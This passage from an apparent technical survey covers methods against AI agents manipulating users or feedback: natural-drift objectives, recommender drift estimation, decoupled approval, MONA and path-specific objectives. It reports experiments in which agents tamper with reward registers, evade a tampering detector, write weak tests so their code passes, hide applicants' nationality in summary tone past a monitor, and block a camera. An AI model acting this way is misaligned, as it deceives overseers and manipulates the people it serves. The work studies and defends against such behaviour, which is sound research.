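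Derek does no better than he did under his initial preferences. He would stay ambitious without the assistant, so the objective scores every step by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant again pushes him into poetry. The clickbait case works the same way, because a user who had never seen the clickbait would still trust the recommender. Carroll and colleagues cite both cases to show that this objective can still reward undesirable influence.

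The paper also considers a stricter rule, under which the system may use only policies that leave the person's evaluative states with the same distribution as under natural drift. Among these, it picks the policy that best satisfies the person at each moment. This rule protects Derek, because pushing him into poetry would change him. But very few policies pass. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing. A music service would have trouble complying, since almost any song might slightly change what a listener wants to hear next.

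### Estimating drift in a recommender system

Using natural drift as a standard requires estimating it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for doing this with recommenders, the programs that choose what people see in a feed. At each step the recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The company running it can observe the slates and the picks but not the preferences behind them.

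The method represents the user's preferences at step t as a vector u_t and the chosen item as a vector x_t. The item's value to the user is the dot product u_t·x_t, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The researchers assume a version of the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to its frequency in the slate times exp(β × value).

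A neural network reads a user's past slates and picks and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The choice model turns that distribution into a prediction of the next pick. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks fit the ones users made, so the network learns how preferences change without any direct observations of them.

The researchers can then simulate a recommender that the company hasn't released. The new recommender produces a slate, the model samples a likely choice from it, and both go into the user's history before the next round. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how users' preferences would change.

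This procedure predicts how current users would change, but an earlier recommender may already have changed them. The researchers therefore added a second procedure, which estimates how a user would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning. One network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and a second uses that estimate to predict how those preferences would have developed. The data don't show what users would have done under a different recommender, so the second network is trained to reconstruct what they did under the one they had.

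The study's ideal of natural change is a person who can take in all the available content and fully controls how their own preferences develop. No such person exists, so the researchers substitute a user whose recommender picks items at random. They then train new recommenders to maximize the expected value of

u_t·x_t + ν₁ (u_0·x_t) + ν₂ (u_t^rnd·x_t)

over time, where u_0 is the user's initial preferences and u_t^rnd the preferences the user would have had at step t with the random recommender. The first term is engagement, the usual target. The other two act as a penalty on changing the user, because content that appeals only to the changed user scores badly on them. The experiments weighted all three terms equally, which makes the objective a compromise between three reference points.

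The tests used simulated users, because no one can check estimates of a real person's hidden preferences. The researchers used a theory from economics to model how users partly adapt their tastes to what they expect the recommender to show them. They also made users with certain preferences choose more predictably. The recommender could get more reward from these users, so it had an incentive to move others towards the same preferences.

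The table gives the average totals for 1,000 simulated users. A short-sighted recommender plans only for the next step, while a far-sighted one plans for the whole period.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
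| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty drove users' preferences into one small region. With random recommendations, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. What users picked was worth 7.49 by the preferences they ended up with, but −1.09 by the preferences they would otherwise have had.

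The penalty raised that second figure to 4.57. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive than it looks because the recommender was trained to increase it. Engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider the drop large, especially since the short-sighted recommender with no penalty achieved 5.71.

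Those results relied on the users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. The researchers therefore repeated the far-sighted training with the learned model in place of the true users. The penalized recommender still scored 15.52 when they checked it against the true preferences, so the learned model was good enough to train on.

The model did less well at evaluating recommenders. It gave the original far-sighted recommender without a penalty a score of 2.05 on the natural-drift measure, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, so a designer could have used it to choose between the two. But an auditor who used it to check only the unpenalized recommender would have seen a positive score and might have approved that recommender.

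The study also tested assumed choice models that were somewhat wrong. The estimates of preferences held up fairly well. Worse choice models predicted users' picks less accurately, and a company can measure that accuracy. This check can miss errors, though, because different preferences can sometimes produce exactly the same picks. Real users would be harder to model than the simulated ones, because their preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect to see in a feed. Carroll and colleagues expect that capturing this would take a much larger and more varied dataset.

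### The person nobody observes

Outside a simulation, nobody can observe how the same person would turn out both with and without the system. A company can test a model of preference drift by how well it predicts clicks, but good predictions for users of the current recommender are only indirect evidence of what those users would have wanted without it.

Randomized trials can show how a group would have turned out, on average, without the agent. Suppose a trial follows the experiments by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. One group talks to the chatbot and another talks to nobody, and belief in the theory afterwards averages 60 out of 100 in the first group and 45 in the second. Because people were assigned at random, the second group shows what the first group would have believed on average without the chatbot, so the average effect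 is 15 points.

The chatbot might have moved everyone up by 15 points, half of them up by 30 and the rest not at all, or half up by 45 and the other half down by 15. All three give the same difference between the averages. Comparing people of the same age and initial beliefs would narrow the range of possibilities, but the result would still be an average over a smaller group.

An assistant that serves individuals needs to know more than what similar people would have preferred on average. Suppose that, without the assistant, 60% of people like a certain user would have come to enjoy cooking and would score a cooking suggestion at 10. The other 40% would have come to dislike cooking and would score the suggestion at −10. If the assistant can't tell which group she would have been in, the suggestion has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. The assistant makes the same suggestion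 to everyone like her, including the people who would have disliked cooking.

An average is enough for some other purposes, such as when a company deciding whether to release a new recommender wants to know how it would affect users in general. Evaluating recommenders before release is the main use that the 2022 study proposes. Natural drift is easier to defend as a test of this kind than as the standard for how an assistant treats one person.

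Even the average becomes harder to estimate over time. The untreated group has to avoid the system for as long as the standard applies, which could be years. Its members may also pick up new tastes or beliefs from friends who use the system. If most people use an assistant, those who refuse it are probably unusual, and other people's use of it still affects them.

Estimating these preferences can also bring back the problem that the standard was meant to solve. The agent can't control what a person would have wanted without it, but it may influence the data used to train a model of those preferences. Suppose a company retrains its drift model every month on the behaviour of its own users, and its assistant makes people love addictive games. If the model fails to separate this effect from natural change, it will predict that people tend to develop such tastes without the assistant, and the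 assistant will get credit for serving tastes it created.

### Choosing the default

For a system that people already use, doing nothing may not be a clear option. An empty feed would send users to another app, which would influence them in its own way. If a therapy chatbot stopped answering in the middle of a crisis, its silence would affect the patient. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues accepted that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argued that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

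The random recommender in the 2022 study avoids the empty feed, but it can only show what is in the catalogue. Suppose an earlier recommender promoted celebrity gossip and video creators responded by producing more of it. Most random slates would then contain gossip, and a user who saw them might learn to enjoy it. The earlier recommender's influence would count as part of natural drift.

Advertising and other AI systems raise the same problem. Suppose that, if this system did nothing, a rival app might turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and let p be the probability that he would be one at a certain step. On average, exposing him to conspiracy content at that step scores

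100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

and doing nothing scores

−100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p.

Exposure scores higher when p is above 11/31, or about 35%. At 40%, for example, exposure scores −20 and inaction −34. The system would therefore show Bob conspiracy content even though he would probably have stayed out of conspiracy theories without it. The real Bob might be someone who had never taken an interest in them.

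If two companies each had an app that was enough to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, removing either app would not change the outcome, because the other would still convert him. Each company could correctly say that its own system made no difference to his natural drift, and both systems would earn reward for exposing him to conspiracy theories.

A designer could define the default as a world without AI systems or advertising. This removes the excuse, but nobody can recruit a control group from that world, and a person who grew up in it might have little in common with the actual user.

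Even with a modest default, the user grows less like the person she would have been without the assistant. On the first day, the two are nearly identical. Suppose the assistant then finds the user a job in another city, where she meets her husband and has two children. Ten years later, the standard is the preferences of a woman who stayed in her home city and never met him or had the children. The user's initial preferences are also out of date by then, but at least she once held them.

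The designer could limit this distance by restarting the comparison every month, so that natural drift begins from the user's current state. But that state includes any influence the assistant had the month before. Suppose that Bob would remain a conspiracy theorist after a single exposure. If the system exposes him on the last step of the month, it receives −100 for that step instead of 10, a loss of 110. From the next step on, the objective uses his influenced evaluation, and the system receives 100 a step instead of 10, so it recovers the loss in two steps. If the comparison restarts at every step, the objective scores each step by Bob's state at the time, which is the same rule that originally made converting him worthwhile.

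### Good influence and bad drift

The natural-drift objective lets a system change someone's mind but stops it from acting on the result. Suppose Charlie would take two years to question his unhealthy patterns of thought by himself, but does so in six months with the chatbot's help. For the next eighteen months, the chatbot is still scored by the preferences of a Charlie who endorses those patterns. It would score better by encouraging them again than by helping the recovered Charlie with what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that using this reference means giving up on helping people improve on their natural drift.

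An AI tutor has the same problem. A student may sign up because she has to pass a statistics exam, and then find that she loves the subject. Without the tutor, she would only have wanted to pass, so the tutor can earn reward for preparing her for the exam but not for helping with the harder proofs she now asks for. It may also lose reward for taking up her evenings.

An agent with a counterfactual reward function may also ignore a real update, as Everitt and colleagues note, if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. This is a serious flaw because people usually correct an assistant in response to something it has done. A man who learns that his assistant has been reading his private messages to plan his diary may tell it to stop. If the assistant had done nothing, he would have had no reason to give that instruction. The reward function he would have written therefore doesn't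 cover his messages, and the assistant may go on reading them.

Using his preferences instead of his written instructions solves part of this. If he would have minded all along, the standard includes his objection, and his complaint is good evidence of it. But if he never cared about privacy until he saw what the assistant could learn about him, the objection exists only because of the assistant, and natural drift leaves it out.

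The standard also gives too much weight to changes the agent didn't cause. Suppose that, if nobody intervened, a man would become a compulsive gambler over the next three years. He would come to want to bet every day, and an assistant that follows the standard would earn more and more reward for placing his bets. If his sister's advice and the assistant's reminders kept him from gambling, the standard would stay the same, because it describes the man he would have become without those reminders. The assistant would then earn reward for placing bets for someone who had never started gambling.

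## Decoupled approval, 2020 to today

Natural drift is hard to use as a standard because nobody can observe the person it describes. A present supervisor can answer questions, but an agent that influences her can also influence her answers. To address this, Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020. The method keeps the supervisor's present judgment as the standard but changes how the agent learns from her scores, so that an action earns no credit for its effect on those scores.

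### Scoring actions by approval

A reward normally describes a single step, and the agent has to work out which actions lead to more reward later. With approval, the supervisor scores an action by how good an idea it is overall, including its later consequences. In REALab's apple task, for example, stepping on the sensor that unlocks the door earns no reward by itself, but a supervisor who knows that a large apple is behind the door would approve of it.

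The agent then only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step, which researchers call myopic optimization. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained agents on human approval this way in 2008, and Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as a general design in 2014.

Optimizing one step at a time removes some of the incentive to influence the supervisor. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist benefited the system only from the third step on, because it lost 100 points on the first exposure. A myopic agent would never accept that loss for higher scores later. But it would still influence the supervisor if doing so raised its score for the same step, which is possible whenever the score arrives after the action has taken effect.

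Myopic optimization also makes the agent depend on the supervisor's foresight. Uesato and colleagues assume she knows the environment well enough that the action she scores highest at each step is the best one in the long run.

### Asking about one action and taking another

The simplest protection is for the supervisor to score each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action can't influence its own score. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the agent would have to wait for her score at every step.

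Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait. At each step the agent uses its policy to make two independent choices. It carries out one of them, the executed action, and asks the supervisor to score the other, the query. The policy-gradient version of the algorithm starts with a policy π_w, where w stands for adjustable parameters such as the weights of a neural network, and repeats these steps:

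1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k from π_w, independently of each other.
3. Carry out a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
4. Receive the observed approval d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). This is the supervisor's true score for k, plus whatever the new state has done to it.
5. Change the parameters from w to w + α d̃ ∇ log π_w(k | s).

In the last step, ∇ log π_w(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely, and the small number α sets the size of the move. A high score for k therefore makes k more likely in future. The executed action a affects the update only by changing the score. If the agent always asks about the action it takes (k = a), the algorithm becomes ordinary approval learning.

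The proof that this works assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. An example is a button that adds points to whatever score the supervisor gives. The observed approval is then δ(s, k) + c_{s′}, where the shift c_{s′} depends on the new state but not on the query. Leaving out α, the expected update is

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π_w(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] × E[∇ log π_w(k | s)].

The first term is the update the agent would make if nobody had tampered with the scores. The second term can be written as a product only because a and k are independent, so the size of the shift has nothing to do with which query the agent happened to draw. The last factor is

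Σ_k π_w(k | s) ∇ log π_w(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π_w(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second term therefore disappears. Intuitively, adding the same amount to every score pushes the agent towards all its options at once, and it can't make all of them more likely.

In ordinary approval learning, the expectation doesn't split into a product. Whenever tampering raises the score, the queried action is the tampering action, so it is credited with the whole increase.

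### Working or tampering

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can work or tamper. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any score.

| Executed action | Query | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

An ordinary approval learner gets feedback only from the first and last rows. Working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled learner tampers on half its steps and half its queries are about tampering, all four rows are equally common. Queries about working then average 6, and queries about tampering average 5. The averages change with how often the agent tampers, but the average for working is always one point higher.

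The shift cancels only on average. Individual scores still jump by 10 while the difference that matters is 1, so a decoupled learner may need many more scores than it would if tampering were impossible.

Independence within each step is also not enough for some algorithms. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's score, and its policy changes as the estimates change. Suppose the agent tampers on 90% of steps in one period and 10% in another of equal length. The average bonus is 9 points in the first period and 1 in the second. Most queries about tampering come from the first period, so their scores average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Most queries about working come from the second, so their scores average 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. Tampering therefore scores higher, even though the two draws were independent at every step.

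Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making the update larger when the query was unlikely. Both periods then count equally for both actions, which restores the averages of 6 and 5. They ran the example 100 times for each version of Q-learning, with random initial estimates. With the correction, the agent favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval learning. The policy-gradient version, which needs no correction, did so in 95 of its 100 runs.

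### Influence that raises only one score

A supervisor in a good mood might score everything higher, and decoupling would cancel the effect. Changing what someone wants usually affects scores less evenly. A user who has come to love addictive games will score games higher, but her scores for help with her tax return won't rise.

Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or influence her, which she scores at 0. Influencing her raises the score she gives to influencing by 20 but doesn't change the score for working, and the effect wears off before the next step. If the agent influences her on a share p of steps, the average scores are 1 for working and 20p for influencing. Working therefore scores higher as long as p is below 5%. At 4%, influencing averages 0.8, but at 6% it averages 1.2, and the agent starts to favor it. The agent then influences her more often, which raises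 the average further. An agent that begins by choosing between the two actions at random influences her on 50% of steps, so influencing averages 10 from the start.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that they violate the assumption behind the proof. They suggest that some guarantee may still hold if the agent rarely takes these actions, as it does in the example when they make up less than 5% of the agent's actions. This could be useful in practice, since an agent that starts with a hundred options tries each only about 1% of the time. But the safe share shrinks as the influence grows. If the bonus were 200 instead of 20, the limit would be 0.5%.

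Bob's ratings shift unevenly too. Exposure to conspiracy content raises his rating of exposure and lowers his rating of doing nothing. Suppose he starts each step in his natural state, and a decoupled learner collects his ratings only after the executed action has affected him. The average ratings then follow the same formulas as in the rival-app example, except that p is now the share of steps on which the agent exposes him. Exposure again has the higher average when p is above about 35%.

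### The supervisor just before the action

The algorithm's built-in reference point for true approval is the judgment of the supervisor as she is just before the agent acts. The true feedback is δ(s, k), where s is the state before the executed action, and any effect of the new state s′ on the score counts as corruption.

In this respect the method resembles the agent that re-fixes its reward function at every step, but approval gives the supervisor more say over her own future. If natural Bob can foresee that the content will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, he can give exposure to it a low score. A tired Diana who knows she'll enjoy the exercise once she has started can approve of the nudge. Both judgments depend on how well people predict their own changes and how much they care about them.

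The reference changes with the supervisor, so it doesn't protect against influence from earlier steps. Suppose the 20-point change is permanent and happened last week. The supervisor now scores influencing at 20 and working at 1 before the agent does anything. The algorithm counts these as her true scores, and decoupling passes them on unchanged. The 5% limit no longer helps, because influencing gets the higher score even if the agent never influences her again.

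A designer could reject those scores and define true reward by last week's supervisor, as Kumar and colleagues defined it by a user's preferences before any manipulation. The lasting change would then count as corruption. But it would still raise only one action's score, so the proof wouldn't cover it, and the agent would learn from the same scores as before.

No single step has to involve much influence. A news editor might supervise a system that writes headlines, and like headlines slightly more dramatic than she is used to. The system gives her what she approves of, and she gets used to it. After a year she approves headlines she would have rejected at the start, even though the system never had an incentive to change her taste and each of her scores was sincere. An agent that used her initial preferences as its standard would have kept writing the old headlines.

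### Apples and registers

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on REALab's apple task, where the agent can tamper by moving the blocks that carry its feedback. The large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones before unlocking the door.

The two blocks in a register, the offset block and the base block, allow different kinds of tampering. Moving the offset block changes only the next reading, because the system repositions that block whenever it writes a score, while moving the base block changes every later reading. Kumar and colleagues intended registers to represent lasting changes in a user's preferences as well as momentary errors in reporting them. A displaced base block is a limited model of a lasting change because it adds the same amount to every later score, as if a supervisor had become more generous about everything.

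The approval scores came from a neural network that the researchers had trained in advance, with secure access to the true reward. The network didn't penalize tampering, since a real supervisor might not recognize it. An episode counted as tampering if the score written to a register and the score the agent read from it ever differed by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, measured over 5,000 episodes.

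| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
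| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from the registers, yet 6% of its episodes still counted as tampering. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate, so it showed no sign of a remaining incentive to tamper. It also earned almost as much true reward as the agent with secure reward.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval itself. The ordinary approval agents didn't go looking for registers, but they picked up or threw the blocks when collecting apples brought them close. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. Two runs are few, but tampering rates varied by less than 3% between them for every method except standard reinforcement learning, which varied by 20% across three runs. The drops from 26% to 12% and from 18% to 6% are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

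The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. The designers subtracted a penalty proportional to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate exceeded one half. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with decoupling, so that the agent at least gains nothing from undetected tampering.

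The experiments support the claim that decoupling works when an agent can corrupt the channel. They don't test what happens when the supervisor changes, because the network that gave the approval scores never changed. The network also gave far more scores than people could. Most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a human supervisor would have had to score actions the agent never took by imagining their consequences each time.

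### Approval for language models

A chatbot's actions are mostly text, which makes it harder to separate the query from the executed action. A supervisor has to read a reply to score it, and reading a persuasive reply may be enough to change her mind. In the earlier example, the influencing action would then receive its 20-point bonus whenever the agent asked about it, even if the agent never sent the reply. The supervisor could score a short description of the reply instead, but the description might leave out whatever made it persuasive.

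Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied myopic approval to language models without decoupling. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and specifically hacks that need at least two steps working together. In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

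r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't enter the calculation. The overseer may think as far ahead as she likes, but her estimate must not use the action's observed consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval for the current step, for instance by making a rater believe that the action will turn out well. The implied reference point is again the overseer at the time of the action, but without decoupling, the action can affect her score.

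Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The model could therefore make the coding task easier by writing less demanding tests, much as an assistant might make its user easier to please.

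Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, and its observed reward rose while its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less observed reward and wrote better code. This pattern appeared across ten runs, although the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model learned to write tests.

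In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers set the correct answers to match nationality every time but the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but called the same finances worrying when the researchers changed her nationality to English. The monitor detected almost none of this, and the agent's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the hidden information. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

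The third experiment used a small grid called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this. The agent could block the camera with one of the boxes, then push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which brought it closer to the planning horizons at which hacking appeared.

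### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve her estimates by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval, in the loan task. They scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the copy's loan decision. The agent therefore gained nothing by coordinating with its own later choices, but it could still gain by coordinating with the copy. It learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and the copy based its decision on that tone.

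Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer in advance. The most restrictive option is to approve an action only if she could complete the plan herself. Their main experiments used a looser rule, under which she predicts how useful the action will be without seeing what the agent does next. She could also delegate the prediction, for instance to a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly predict a high reward, and she would then approve the summary without knowing why they expected it to do well.

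Keeping outcomes out of the score discards any useful information they contain. Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, needs only one reply, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Some researchers have proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply before they score it, which could help them see through flattery. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback can bring back multi-step hacking, as the loan experiment showed. They prefer other methods against sycophancy, such as giving the overseer better tools for judging each reply.

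The designer also has to decide how much the agent may do in one step. If a step is a single reply, the agent has no incentive to use its first ten replies to make a user more receptive to the eleventh, but it does have that incentive if a step is a whole conversation that includes all eleven. Shorter steps give more protection, but they require the overseer to judge the usefulness of smaller pieces of a plan.

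### What the agent gives up

An agent trained on an overseer's predictions can't easily learn strategies she wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have rejected it. But the agent can still perform better than she could herself. If approval accurately estimates the reward an expert would go on to earn, an agent that optimizes perfectly does at least as well as the expert.

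Multi-step hacks can still happen under this method, since an action that looks good by itself may set one up by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks. They thought the method wasn't worth the loss in performance for the systems of early 2025 and recommended monitoring instead. They expected this to change once agents became capable of hacks that nobody could detect.

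Their results depend on good approval scores, and Heath (2026) shows how much in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. An ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With exact approval scores, a MONA agent never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

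Heath then replaced the exact scores with learned ones. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of hacking, and approval was the difference between them. The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe, and longer training could produce either a competent agent or one that hacks.

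Heath also suggests trying the method on recommender systems, which can learn to shift users' preferences gradually towards more engaging content. Myopic optimization suits this problem because a recommender that isn't rewarded for later clicks has no incentive to change users' tastes over time. Heath expects the hard part to be building an approval score that measures real value to the user. If users supply the scores, their tastes may still shift as a side effect of what they watch, and their later approval will reflect the new tastes.

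## Path-specific objectives, from 2022

Myopic training removes an agent's reason to change its user over time, but it also withholds credit for every other later effect the overseer doesn't foresee. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a narrower restriction. Their agent plans ahead and gets credit for most effects of its actions, but not for reward that comes through changes in the user's preferences or in any other part of the world the designer wants to protect.

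The designer then doesn't have to decide which preferences a user ought to have. The agent can respond to the preferences it finds but gains nothing by altering them.

### Robust and delicate state

The proposal divides the state of the world at each step into a robust part s and a delicate part z. A part of the world is delicate if it is subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are a likely example.

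A state can be subtle because its values have no defensible ranking, or because the designers cannot describe the ranking well. It can also be subtle because a reward for it cannot be enforced. For example, if z is the program that computes the agent's reward, an altered program might no longer penalize the agent for the alteration. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as when a trading system would profit from moving a market price.

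Leaving z out of the reward formula doesn't solve the problem, because z also affects s. If a recommender earns a point per click, its reward has no term for the user's opinions, but those opinions determine what the user clicks.

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. Evidence that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories shows that beliefs can be manipulated, but it doesn't contradict this suggestion, because those chatbots were trying to change people's beliefs.

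### Scoring an action with the default state

The method relies on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen routes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online. Suppose this raises test scores by 5 points because students can replay the lecture, but also reduces attendance, which lowers scores by 8 points. The total effect is −3. To find the effect that bypasses attendance, one calculates how much scores would change if the lecture were online but attendance stayed as it would have been otherwise, which gives +5.

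A path-specific objective does the same with the delicate state. At each decision, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Assume a policy π for its later actions, namely the one it currently expects to follow.
2. Take a default action ā, such as doing nothing.
3. Work out Z_ā, the values the delicate state would have at later steps after the default action.
4. For each candidate action a, simulate what would follow, but use Z_ā wherever the simulation calls for the delicate state.
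5. Carry out the candidate with the highest simulated total reward.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example in which a site shows a user five links in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks each cat link with probability 50%. They click the first panda link with probability 40%, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda links therefore bring 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat links bring about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. A path-specific agent calculates as if the user's opinion of pandas never changed. Each panda link then has a 40% chance of a click and the five together bring about 0.66 clicks, so this agent shows cats.

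Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper states the general result. The score for a candidate action is

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε),

the total reward when the agent takes a and then follows π, with the delicate state set to Z_ā. The symbol ε stands for chance events, which are the same for the default and the candidate. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus the reward expected from the default action, but that amount is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice.

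Under the proposition, the agent also has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. In the causal influence diagram, the method deletes every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's present and future actions, and from the robust state at the same steps. The arrows from the robust state are deleted because the agent could otherwise change a user's tastes indirectly, by changing what the user's friends talk about. These deletions leave no directed path from the action to the delicate state, which a control incentive requires. The agent's actions can still affect the delicate state in the real world, but the agent chooses them using the edited diagram.

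Farquhar and colleagues used the same criterion for MONA in 2025. Unlike MONA, a path-specific objective excludes only effects that pass through the delicate state, so a recommender can still plan to earn a user's loyalty over many months.

### Choosing what to put in place of the real state

The proposition holds for any default, but some defaults give more sensible behaviour than others. The 2022 paper suggests three ways to fill in the delicate state.

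| Method | Value used for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What a trusted default policy would lead to | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule about the state's usual changes predicts | The designer knows how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | The designer can record the state and expects little change |

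Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. If the delicate state is instead the one the agent's own actions would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several designs from earlier sections are versions of this method. Current-reward-function optimization uses a fixed state, with the reward parameters as the delicate part of the world. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* (2021), whose reward comes from a frozen model of the user's preferences, also uses a fixed state. Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline with the safe policy as the default. In decoupled approval, the delicate state is the feedback mechanism. The executed action is the default because it determines how corrupted the feedback is, and the query is the candidate that the agent scores under that corruption.

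Decoupled approval is unusual because its default comes from the agent's own policy. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the standard proofs that training converges apply only if the default does not depend on the current policy. Consistent with this, Q-learning needed a correction because the rate of tampering changed with the policy.

A path-specific objective matches frozen preferences exactly only if the preferences affect nothing but the reward. Under frozen preferences, an assistant could gain by frightening a man about dehydration, because the fear would make him drink more. A path-specific assistant simulates a man whose target never changes, so he drinks the same amount however much it frightens him, and it gains nothing by doing so.

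The agent also repeats its calculation from the actual state at every decision, which matters when a person has already changed. Suppose the default is to do nothing and Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. As under the natural-drift objective, the agent plans to show him conspiracy content once and then stop. But the exposure keeps him influenced, so the same calculation at the next step produces the same plan, and the agent goes on showing him the content forever. The natural-drift objective avoids this because it calculates his drift only once, from the start.

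### Ignoring a channel, in 2016

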